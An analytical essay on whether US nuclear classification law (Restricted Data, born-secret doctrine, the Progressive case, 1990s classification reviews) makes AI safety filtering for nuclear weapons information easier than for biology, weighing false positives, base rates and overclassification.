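# Whether nuclear classification makes AI filtering easier than in biology

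## The argument and what "easier" could mean

AI developers try to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, from helping anyone build a nuclear or biological weapon. One of their main tools is the filter, an automatic system that detects unwanted content so that the company can remove it, block it or pass it to a person for review. One line of argument holds that filters should be easier to make for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because the US government has defined and guarded nuclear weapons information since 1946, whereas biologists publish most of their findings openly, including findings about dangerous pathogens. If the legal definition does make filtering easier, governments might want to draw up a similar one for biology. Otherwise, the success of a nuclear filter is poor evidence about what developers can expect in other fields.

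The question became pressing in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science written for governments, major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not exclude that the models would help novices create biological weapons. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was among them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefense experts scored participants who had Claude with its safeguards removed much higher than those who had only the internet. A written plan is still far from a working weapon, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 found no sign that AI helped, though it had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols.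 Anthropic described its new protections, which cover both nuclear and biological weapons, as a precaution.

In April 2026 more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and the US national laboratories met at Asilomar in California to discuss biological and nuclear weapons. After the meeting, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI will affect the two threats differently, even if the problems of governing them are connected.

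### Where a filter can sit

A developer can remove selected documents from the training data before training a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the industry body of the leading AI companies, lists the usual methods, which range from simple keyword lists to models trained to recognize subtler patterns. Training-data filtering is attractive because nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. But the Forum also explains why it is seldom enough. Papers on pathogens help a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a pathogen, so removing all of them would make the model much less useful for medicine and science. A model may also combine individually harmless documents into a dangerous answer. And a user can restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation or training the model further.

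Other filters work on conversations. A filter on the user's prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, while a filter on the model's answer can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. Anthropic uses both in real time for biology, to block what it calls a narrow class of harmful information. Filters can also flag misuse without blocking it. The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, helps the company spot misuse in a share of Claude's traffic.

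Conversation filters work only where the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, can run it without a filter. Training-data filtering is then one of the few protections that remain in the downloaded model. This matters a good deal in biology, because most of the specialized biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

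### Two kinds of error, and why rarity matters

Most such filters rely on an AI classifier, a model that labels text, for example as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to the labeler behind an email spam filter. A classifier can flag a harmless item as harmful, such as a student's nuclear engineering coursework (a false positive), or miss a harmful item (a false negative). Developers can usually reduce one error at the expense of the other by making the filter stricter or more lenient, so a high detection rate means little without knowing how many harmless items the filter also flags. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a biology benchmark that scores models on both kinds of error. SecureBio starts from the premise that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and only a small part is hazardous.

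That imbalance has a large effect on any filter. The base rate is the share of all items that are in fact harmful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 95 and miss 5. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so that fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

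d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. In the example, cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about one in twelve, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% barely changes it.

Figures from biology show how low a base rate can be. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American Society for Microbiology began to screen manuscripts submitted to its 11 journals for security risks. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academies report, reports that 313 of the 13,929 manuscripts in 2002 received special screening, mainly because they dealt with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most tightly. Two of the 313, or about one in 7,000 of all the manuscripts, went on to the full publication board, and even a referral to the board did not mean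 that a paper was dangerous. An AI classifier with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 139 harmless manuscripts that year.

Rarity also makes filters hard to test. A developer who tries 300 harmless prompts and sees no false alarms can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below about 1%. In the example of a million conversations, that could mean anywhere from zero to about 10,000 false alarms. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what people actually ask.

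### Classification and classifiers

"Classification" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. When a government classifies information, an official or a law marks it as secret, and people who disclose it may face punishment. An AI classifier assigns a label, usually based on patterns in the examples its makers gave it, and the label has no legal force.

Most US government secrets are classified under presidential executive orders. Nuclear weapons information falls instead under the Atomic Energy Act, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. The original Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information, and Quist's *Security Classification of Information* identifies only one other, the 1954 Act that replaced it. Restricted Data, the Act's main category, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas other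 information becomes secret only when the government classifies it. This doctrine is known as "born secret," and Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that it could well apply to the output of an AI model.

Secret information and dangerous information only partly overlap. Some secret nuclear information concerns how the military stores and maintains its weapons, which is of limited use to someone trying to build one. A paper on a pathogen can be dangerous even though it is entirely public. The argument that nuclear filtering is easier depends on the overlap being large, because it uses the legal marking of secrecy as a substitute for the label needed for filtering, which is whether the information is dangerous.

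### The argument in five premises

No author seems to have made the full argument about AI filters. Parts of it exist, and the most complete comes from a National Academies committee that wrote before AI filtering was an issue. The committee compared biology with nuclear weapons and cryptography to assess whether the government should restrict publication in the life sciences. In the nuclear field, it found a pervasive system of secrecy that most scientists and the public accepted, and civilian uses that governments had "cordoned off" from weapons work. In biology, it found "no bright line" between defensive and offensive uses of knowledge, an enormous literature, and researchers with little experience of working with security agencies. The committee concluded that mandatory information controls in the life sciences would be difficult and expensive and would probably gain little.

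More recently, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) supplied another part of the argument. It credits the nuclear field with "mature security frameworks" that biosecurity lacks, although the phrase refers to protecting materials and facilities, not weapons information. Combined and applied to filters, the parts make the following argument.

1. US law settles with authority which nuclear information is sensitive.
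2. A workable line separates that information from civilian nuclear content, such as reactor engineering, nuclear medicine and arms control policy.
3. Developers can turn the legal definition into something a filter can use.
4. The protected information is not already public.
5. Biology lacks these advantages.

Therefore, filtering is easier for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

The first premise looks the safest, but it gives the argument little support without the third. Much of the detail behind the legal definition is in classification guides, which tell officials topic by topic what is secret and are often secret themselves. A company whose staff have no security clearances cannot simply feed these guides to an AI classifier, so someone inside the government has to produce a version that outsiders may see.

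The second premise is more contestable than the committee's phrase suggests. Governments cordoned off institutions, materials and technologies but could not do the same to the physics. Anthropic calls nuclear technology "inherently dual-use" because the same principles serve reactors and weapons. The National Academies committee itself noted that US policy discouraged civilian nuclear power in some countries partly because the skills carry over to weapons. The hard cases for a filter are the harmless texts that most resemble harmful ones, so the difficulty of filtering depends on how much of that text exists and how many people have honest reasons to ask about it.

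The fourth premise has an odd consequence for training data. If the secrets have stayed secret, text from the public internet contains none of them, so a training-data filter could remove only public material from which a model might work out a secret. If some of the secrets have leaked, the filter has more to remove, but a determined person can also find them without a model. Either way, the secrecy of a topic does not by itself show how much a filter achieves.

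The last premise compares the two fields, and it could be true now but stop being true later. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticize US policy on dual-use research, meaning research useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The policy asks scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which they consider too vague. They propose sorting pathogen data into five tiers under objective rules, but their draft tiers still rest on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They acknowledge that much work remains and would have an expert board specify the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong in each tier. If the board succeeded, biology would have much of what the first premise claims for the nuclear field. Failure after serious effort would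 suggest that the difficulty lies in biology itself and not in the absence of a law.

### Four meanings of "easier"

The conclusion of the argument also needs some unpacking, since "easier" can refer to at least four different tasks.

The first is deciding what the filter should catch. The nuclear field has a head start here because officials have spent decades deciding what to classify and revising those decisions, and they have the authority to settle disputes. A company writing a rule for biology has to make many of these judgments itself or borrow them from lists and policies that governments made for other purposes.

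Building the detector is a separate job from writing the rule it applies. An AI classifier either learns from examples or follows written instructions that someone has to test against examples, so openness helps. Developers can draw both concerning and harmless text from biology's vast published literature, but the government may not hand over the most informative nuclear examples. A precise rule may therefore be harder to teach than a vaguer one with plenty of published examples. Anthropic and the NNSA got around this by generating artificial prompts, so nobody had to share secrets or users' conversations.

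Checking that the filter works requires someone who knows the right answers. For nuclear information, that person often needs a security clearance and may be unable to explain to the developer why a label is wrong. Some biological information is also sensitive, but a developer can hire virologists and discuss most cases with them openly.

OpenAI's treatment of the two fields shows that filtering can be easier in one sense but not in another. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, places biological and chemical weapons among its "tracked" categories, with defined capability thresholds and safeguards attached to each. A tracked risk must meet several criteria, including being measurable. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research" category, for which OpenAI plans to consult the US government while "accounting for the complexity of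 classified information handling." So OpenAI had no defined threshold for the field with the firmer legal definition. It does not state which criteria the nuclear category failed to meet, and secrecy may be only part of the reason. As of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Finally, "easier" might mean that a given amount of filtering reduces more risk. This depends on what other obstacles a person would face in getting a weapon. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* rated the risk of AI widening access to nuclear weapons as lower than for biological and chemical ones, mainly because the necessary materials are hard to get. Anthropic observes that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized laboratory kits have been lowering such barriers in biology. An accurate nuclear filter might therefore reduce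 risk very little, because few people could have used the information it blocks, while a cruder filter in biology could reduce it more.

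## How US law defines nuclear weapons information

Congress defined Restricted Data in a single sentence of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act forms part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, one of the titles into which federal law is divided. The definition takes in "all data concerning" three subjects:

1. the "design, manufacture, or utilization" of atomic weapons
2. production of special nuclear material
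3. use of that material to produce energy

Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else regulators add to the list. An atomic weapon is a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count as part of the weapon if it is separable. "Design" includes both the drawings and the research data behind them. The definition of nuclear weapons information does not depend on whether the information is dangerous, and it makes no exception for facts that are old or well known.

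The third subject, the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, extends the definition well beyond weapons. Most commercial power reactors run on uranium slightly enriched in the isotope 235, which counts as special nuclear material, so an ordinary textbook account of how they generate electricity literally fits this description. The textbook is legal because the definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Civilian nuclear engineering is therefore open because officials released the information over the years, not because Congress limited the definition to weapons.

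The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have freed "basic scientific" information and restricted only "related technical" information. The House Government Operations Committee, which reviewed this history in 1980, found that McMahon's committee moved toward tighter control during almost four months of hearings and closed sessions, as news of Soviet atomic espionage was breaking. McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction and created Restricted Data instead. Quist adds that the line had proved hard to draw, and that Congress came to see atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument, which needs a workable line between weapons information and civilian information.

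By the early 1950s companies wanted to build reactors, and Congress accommodated them in the 1954 Act by changing the test for releasing data, without narrowing the definition. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of the whole field, could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. The 1954 Act allowed release where there was no "undue risk." Quist calls the earlier test severe and says the later one left more room for judgment. He credits the 1954 changes with eventually making much atomic energy information public. In 1955 the Commission also began issuing permits that let companies use reactor data that was still secret.

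### Born secret in doctrine and in practice

Because secrecy follows from the definition, nobody has to decide that a new fact is Restricted Data. In Quist's account, the government can remove information from the category but cannot add to it. The House committee found that the Commission adopted this idea as a working assumption without using the term "born classified." As a result, virtually all of the hundreds of thousands of documents from the wartime bomb project needed a review before release. The Act does not describe Restricted Data as "classified," but Quist infers that status from the provisions on declassifying it.

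Current practice is less absolute. The Department of Energy took over the Commission's authority in this area and first turned its procedures into a regulation in the late 1990s. The department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) introduced the present version, 10 CFR Part 1045, which applies across the government. Under the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification has examined it. The director may classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt.

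Quist objected to the same doubt rule in the earlier version of the regulation. He argued that if information that meets the definition is already secret, an official cannot decline to classify it, and he doubted that the Act allows so much discretion. On this strict reading, everything that meets the statutory definition is classified, whereas the department treats the definition as a starting point and classifies only some of what it covers. A developer who copied the words of the statute into a filter would be adopting the strict reading and would block most of nuclear engineering.

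The Act does not forbid private individuals or companies to produce Restricted Data, but it restricts passing it on. Quist notes that a person could in theory originate a secret and then have no right to possess it without a security clearance. As a safeguard, Part 1045 allows only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify private information, personally and in writing, and requires the department to announce the decision publicly, though without details. A secretary first used this power in June 2001, to classify information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes.

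The safeguard is hard to reconcile with the "born secret" doctrine, since a private invention is supposedly secret as soon as it exists and yet needs a cabinet member's signature to be classified. The procedure also suits a rare invention much better than a chatbot. If the doctrine does cover AI output, as Zhang and Henderson contend, no secretary could rule on every answer a chatbot gives.

The penalties depend heavily on intent. Under the U.S. Code, a person who communicates Restricted Data to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison. If the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data that way, the maximum is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data can also bring a life sentence, but these offenses require actual intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation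 an advantage. A milder provision covers people who have worked for the government, served in the armed forces, or held a government contract or a nuclear license. They commit an offense if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, whatever their motive, but the maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. Quist knew of only one lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply, the 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*.

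These tests of intent are of little use to a filter, which can examine the text of a conversation, and perhaps earlier conversations from the same account, but rarely has good evidence of what the user means to do. A developer can instead borrow the Act's description of the subject matter.

### How officials decide what is secret

When new information appears to fall within the definition, the director of the Office of Classification first checks that classifying it would not serve a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of the law or sparing an agency embarrassment. No one may use the category to withhold information that concerns only the environment or public health and safety.

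The director then consults two published lists of presumptions. One list covers six areas of information presumed to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the vulnerabilities of US weapons, details of the critical steps in producing nuclear materials, and features of military reactors that civilian reactors do not share. The other covers 14 areas presumed to be unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors, the generic effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced. The director can depart from either list for good reason.

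Seven criteria guide the final judgment. Two concern the danger that AI developers worry about most, which is that the information would significantly help an adversary, or help terrorists, to obtain a nuclear weapon. The director also considers whether publication would help others to counter US weapons or would damage foreign relations. The director weighs these risks against the information's value to public debate, education and the economy, and against any savings or public acceptance that openness would bring to a government program. The remaining criterion is whether knowledgeable people already know the information so well that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the system.

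So an official may leave a somewhat dangerous fact unclassified because specialists all know it or because the public has a strong interest in it. A filter that reproduced the government's labels perfectly would let that fact through.

The director classifies information at one of three levels, according to the harm that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level is Confidential for undue risk, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. These levels reflect harm to US national security in general, so highly classified information would not necessarily help anyone build a bomb.

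Officials record their decisions in the classification guides, which trained reviewers apply to documents. Part 1045 calls these reviewers "derivative classifiers," but they are people, not AI classifiers. They work only in subjects in which they have expertise, and they must repeat their training every two years.

If no guide or properly marked source document covers a case, they must refer the question to the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance answers it and, if a new decision is needed, must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret. A conversation filter has to return a result within moments, so it can refer a hard case for review only if the company is willing to block the answer until the review is finished.

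Agencies must withhold even the unclassified guides from anyone without a need to know, along with unclassified documents that contain topics from the Department of Energy's guides. The public can read only less detailed material, such as the department's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2018), which lists subject areas that may indicate a document contains classified nuclear information. A reader can use such a list to decide when to call in a reviewer, but not to predict what the reviewer will decide.

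Under Part 1045, combining unclassified information can also make it classified. Two unclassified facts may form a classified statement when joined in a particular way. A large collection of similar unclassified items may also become classified because of how completely its author selected and arranged them, and in that case reviewers do not mark individual passages. An AI classifier that scores one document or message at a time cannot detect these combinations, because each piece it examines is unclassified.

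Another rule bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether something in the open literature is secret or technically accurate, because a confirmation could do more harm than the original publication. The reasoning is sound, but the rule blocks an obvious way to build a filter. A developer could easily gather thousands of public texts about nuclear weapons, but a physicist with a clearance would ordinarily have to refuse to sort the secret ones from the rest.

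### How information leaves the category

Congress required a continuous review of Restricted Data to find what the government could publish without undue risk. Today the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, who oversees the Office of Classification, makes that decision using the same seven criteria. The Department of Defense must agree if the information relates mainly to the military use of weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the president settles any disagreement.

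The Department of Energy reviews its classification guides at least once every five years, and any member of the public may propose that it declassify something. But unlike many other government secrets, documents containing Restricted Data never become public automatically after a set time, and a leak does not automatically declassify them. The interagency panel that hears appeals about ordinary classified information has no power over Restricted Data, so the departments in charge of it make the final decisions.

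Part 1045 also lets the director classify new information in a previously declassified subject area, unless the information has already spread widely in the open literature. According to Quist, officials had earlier understood the Act to mean that they could not reclassify Restricted Data once they had released it. A filter based on the government's decisions would therefore need updating when officials classify information as well as when they declassify it.

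Part 1045 has recently looked less permanent than the Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May as part of a wider deregulation effort, would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the secretary renewed it. The department withdrew the rule in July after receiving objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Restricted Data would remain in force without Part 1045, because Congress created it by statute. But the published presumptions and criteria would disappear, and they are the most useful parts of the system for people outside the government who want to know what counts as Restricted Data.

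### Neighboring categories

Several other legal categories surround Restricted Data, and a text can fall outside it without being free to share.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified despite its name, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* notes. It generally concerns how the military uses nuclear weapons. The Departments of Energy and Defense move information into this category so that the armed forces can handle it under ordinary military clearances.

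Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information covers unclassified details that the Department of Energy may withhold, such as security measures at its nuclear facilities. Congress authorized these controls in 1981, a year after it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similar powers over security information about commercial plants.

Export controls can apply even to nuclear information that isn't secret. Under 10 CFR Part 810, American companies and individuals need government authorization before they give certain kinds of nuclear technology or assistance to foreign recipients. The rule exempts publicly available information. Whether authorization is needed depends largely on who receives the help and where, and these details are often missing from the text a filter checks.

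### Four requests

To judge how useful the law is in practice, suppose four people ask a chatbot questions for innocent reasons, and its developer wants to block only what the law treats as secret.

A nurse might ask how hospitals use medical isotopes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, these are generally "byproduct material," a category that includes most radioactive products of reactors and, since 2005, many materials that particle accelerators make for medical use. The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention byproduct material, so the statute alone places the question outside that definition. There could be doubt only if the nurse then asked about producing enriched uranium, which some isotope manufacturers have used as a raw material.

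Suppose an engineering student asks for help with reactor coursework. A developer who applied only the statute would wrongly block the request, because the third part of the definition covers power reactors. The developer also has to know what the government has declassified. Most of that is in the published presumptions, under which information about civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle is presumed open, except for enrichment technology. Within enrichment, general descriptions and theory are presumed open, and the details of critical steps are presumed classified. A textbook chapter clearly falls under the first presumption and a plant's engineering manual under the second, but the developer would need a classification guide to judge an advanced problem set that falls between them.

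A historian's question about nuclear tests in the 1950s also falls within the statute if "utilization" of atomic weapons has its ordinary broad meaning. The presumptions again correct this by treating the fact, time, location and approximate yield of US tests as unclassified. But information does not become public merely because it is old. Officials presume that specific deployments and detailed weapon designs are classified, even when the designs are for retired weapons. Neither the Act nor Part 1045 would show whether the place where the United States once stationed a particular weapon has been declassified.

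Finally, a novelist asks for realistic design parameters for a nuclear weapon. The statute and the presumptions both indicate that these are classified, and the novelist's good intentions affect only the possible penalties. A cautious developer can refuse without consulting any guide. Answering as fully as the law permits is harder, because the government has declassified some general facts about weapons, and only a guide shows in detail which ones.

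US law does provide an authority to decide what is sensitive and a procedure for doing so, as the first premise of the argument holds. Biology would benefit considerably from an office that had to answer hard questions within 90 days. But an AI company working only from public documents can recognize just the clearest cases of sensitive information and much of what is clearly not sensitive. For borderline cases, it must either block more than the law requires or get help from someone who can read the classification guides.

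## When classification covers too much

The objection to the argument's second premise is that Congress made the legal category very broad. The premise needs a workable line between weapons information and civilian nuclear content, so it assumes something like a law that covers little beyond what is dangerous. Under such a law, blocking more than it requires would be a tolerable way to handle borderline cases. But a filter that copied the actual category would also block information that was classified needlessly, and would turn away physicists, reactor engineers, historians and people who want to argue about nuclear policy.

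### The Progressive case

The best-known dispute over the limits of the category began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and department employees, as Zhang and Henderson recount, and had pieced together an explanation that was not widely known. He had not used classified documents. His motive was political. In 1979 he argued that citizens needed the information to form opinions about the weapons, and he later described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland 2005).

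The department's director of classification and another senior official concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages so the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government sued. District Judge Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) describe what followed.

The government conceded that some of the information was already public but maintained that a core had never appeared in print. It also argued that even if each fact were public, it would be dangerous to present concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Under this theory, a writer can create secret information by combining public facts.

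Warren largely agreed. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything published before. He also thought the author's skill mattered, since someone has to recognize which public facts are important and ask the right questions about them. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail, but he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people.

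Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk." Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe important rights, but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, led by a lawyer or retired judge. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, an order forbidding publication until the court reached a final decision.

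The court never ruled on the law. After about six months, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). *The Progressive* had wanted a ruling and resisted the government's attempt to avoid one, according to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*. It ran Morland's article as its cover story in November 1979.

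The case gives some reason to think that a filter could separate sensitive technical material from political debate if it scored passages instead of whole documents. The government objected only to certain technical passages, and Warren saw no plausible reason why a debate about secrecy needed them. Officials evidently thought they could separate the sensitive parts from the political ones even within one article.

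Weapons experts disagreed about which parts of Morland's article were sensitive. Hans Bethe, an eminent physicist, swore for the government that sizable portions were Restricted Data and did not appear in the public literature. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the main witness for publication, according to Morland's *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. A developer who asked both men to label the article for an AI classifier would have received conflicting answers.

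The theory that a combination of public facts can be classified makes filtering even harder. A collection of 1,000 public facts contains nearly 500,000 possible pairs, too many for anyone to review to find the few that are secret. A developer who does not know which combinations are secret can only block the individual facts, many of which are ordinary physics, or hope to recognize the secret conclusion when the model produces it. Combining scattered facts is also one of the main things people use language models for.

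### Doubts about prior restraint

US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, violates the First Amendment. Warren wrote that, to his knowledge, his injunction would be the first of its kind against a publication in American history. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case wrote that the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

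Warren thought the government had met even this test. He also saw important differences from the Pentagon Papers case. Those documents dealt with past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had authorized an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act did authorize one, and Warren held that it was neither vague nor overbroad as applied to Morland's article.

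That holding is weak support for the second premise. It was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a detailed account of a hydrogen bomb, which is close to a central example of what the definition covers, so it settles little about borderline cases. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born secret doctrine. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial could force the government to reveal more secrets. Judges have therefore had few opportunities to narrow the category.

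The First Amendment restrains the government, however, and leaves a company free to decide what its own chatbot will discuss. Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse questions that Congress could not forbid people to answer. The constitutional doubt would matter much more if the government required companies to use a particular filter. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as those people's speech. A rule that restricted such text by topic would probably have to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A mandatory filter for weapon designs might meet that standard. A filter that covered all three subjects in the Act's definition, without the exception for declassified data, would be much less likely to meet it because it would cover most of reactor engineering.

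### A commercial process that became secret

Morland wrote about a weapon, but Restricted Data also covers technology that companies develop for civilian use. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began work on the SILEX laser enrichment process in 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to develop it further. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the secretary of energy had classified "certain elements" of the process, but it did not identify them.

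Officials explained that the process could help enrich uranium for weapons as well as power plants, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) in Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter. The owners did not contest the classification, so no court examined it.

Secrecy News later corrected its claim that SILEX was the only privately generated information the government had ever classified in this way. The head of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification remembered at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers. A former head of the office recalled that in the early 1970s officials had considered some of a private company's fusion technology classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on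 secrecy.

SILEX is not a clear example of excessive classification. Enrichment is one of the main routes to fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear explosive needs, and a government worried about the spread of weapons has good reason to keep a cheaper method secret. Secrecy also didn't end the project, which moved on to test operations and the licensing of a commercial plant in North Carolina, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

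The case does suggest that civilian and weapons information can't be cleanly separated. The same process serves both purposes, and the government classifies some information about it without disclosing exactly where the line is. An AI developer could block every question about laser enrichment, including those from investors and people who live near a proposed plant. Or it could allow general descriptions, which the published presumptions treat as open, but it would then have to guess which details are classified.

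### The reviews of the 1990s

The best evidence of overclassification comes from the government and its own advisers. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, then secretary of energy, began a campaign for openness. She disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all US nuclear tests secret, including some that had released radiation into the environment.

Two years later the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) quoted an earlier study based on interviews throughout the department's facilities. The interviewers had found "an almost universal belief that there is too much material to protect." The council's committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas," meaning very strict protection for a small, sharply defined body of information and much less secrecy for the information around it. It also wanted officials to treat information as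 open unless someone could give a reason to classify it.

The Department of Energy then reviewed its own rules. Seven working groups of people with security clearances went through the 50 or so classification guides that headquarters had issued. About 800 local guides were also in use. The department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) concluded that the "born classified" approach itself encouraged overclassification, because information became secret without any official having to decide that it should be.

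Some of the group's examples resemble the mistakes a crude filter would make. The department generally marked a whole document at the level of its most sensitive passage, whereas most agencies marked each part separately. Officials classified nearly all information about processing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at weapons production sites, while fusion researchers worked openly with much of the same information. Sometimes even the fact that a material was associated with a weapons site was secret, which complicated waste disposal. Secrecy about stockpiles and production had also restrained public debate about nuclear policy, the environment and safety.

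The group proposed declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly, so it thought the existing system restricted too much peripheral information and didn't protect the most sensitive information well enough. These numbers aren't enough to calculate a filter's error rate, because a single topic may affect thousands of documents or very few.

Meserve, Albright and colleagues (1997), an advisory panel to the department, supported less secrecy but warned against declassifying too freely, citing Iraq. In 1991 international inspectors discovered an Iraqi enrichment program based on an American design from the 1940s, which the nuclear powers had long considered obsolete. The panel observed that the oldest and simplest weapon designs may be the most attractive to a country starting out. A developer who assumed that only modern information was dangerous would make the filter too lenient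 on these old designs.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the review group chose well. The department classified both the list of 62 topics and the list of 137. The group explained that it often could not give its reasons for or against disclosure without using secret arguments. The National Research Council had already noted a concern that the public knew too little about the boundary between open and secret information, and that much of what was known about it was also classified. It warned that people without clearances might be at a serious disadvantage when commenting on the rules.

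Classification also makes a filter's accuracy harder to measure. A weapons physicist who sees a needless refusal on a topic close to classified information may not be able to report it, because explaining the mistake could reveal what is classified. People outside the government can complain but cannot show that they are right. A developer may therefore hear about few false positives where they are most likely, and wrongly conclude that the filter is accurate there.

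### Applying the Act to AI

Zhang and Henderson take the *Progressive* case as a guide to how courts might treat language models. If Morland could produce Restricted Data by combining public information, a model could do the same. They see a "high chance" of liability when a model's output contains such a combination. They add that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer's outputs for evaluation.

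They are more tentative about the model itself. Its weights, or internal parameters, might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If a developer kept the model on its own servers and could prevent it from disclosing secrets, perhaps only its outputs could be born secret. That argument is harder to make for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot rely on a conversation filter or recall the model after release.

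Zhang and Henderson also think a company's own warnings could be used against it. The Act requires "reason to believe", and in their reading, Warren inferred this largely from the harm the article could do. The government might make the same inference about a developer that had publicly warned that its models could pose nuclear risks.

All of this rests on an analogy with one nonbinding decision. "High chance" also seems too strong for an answer that repeats published information, because Warren relied on his finding that Morland's article contained concepts missing from the public literature. The analogy works best for a model that deduces something new and important about weapons. Even then, the government would have to reconcile the claim with its own rule that only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify private information.

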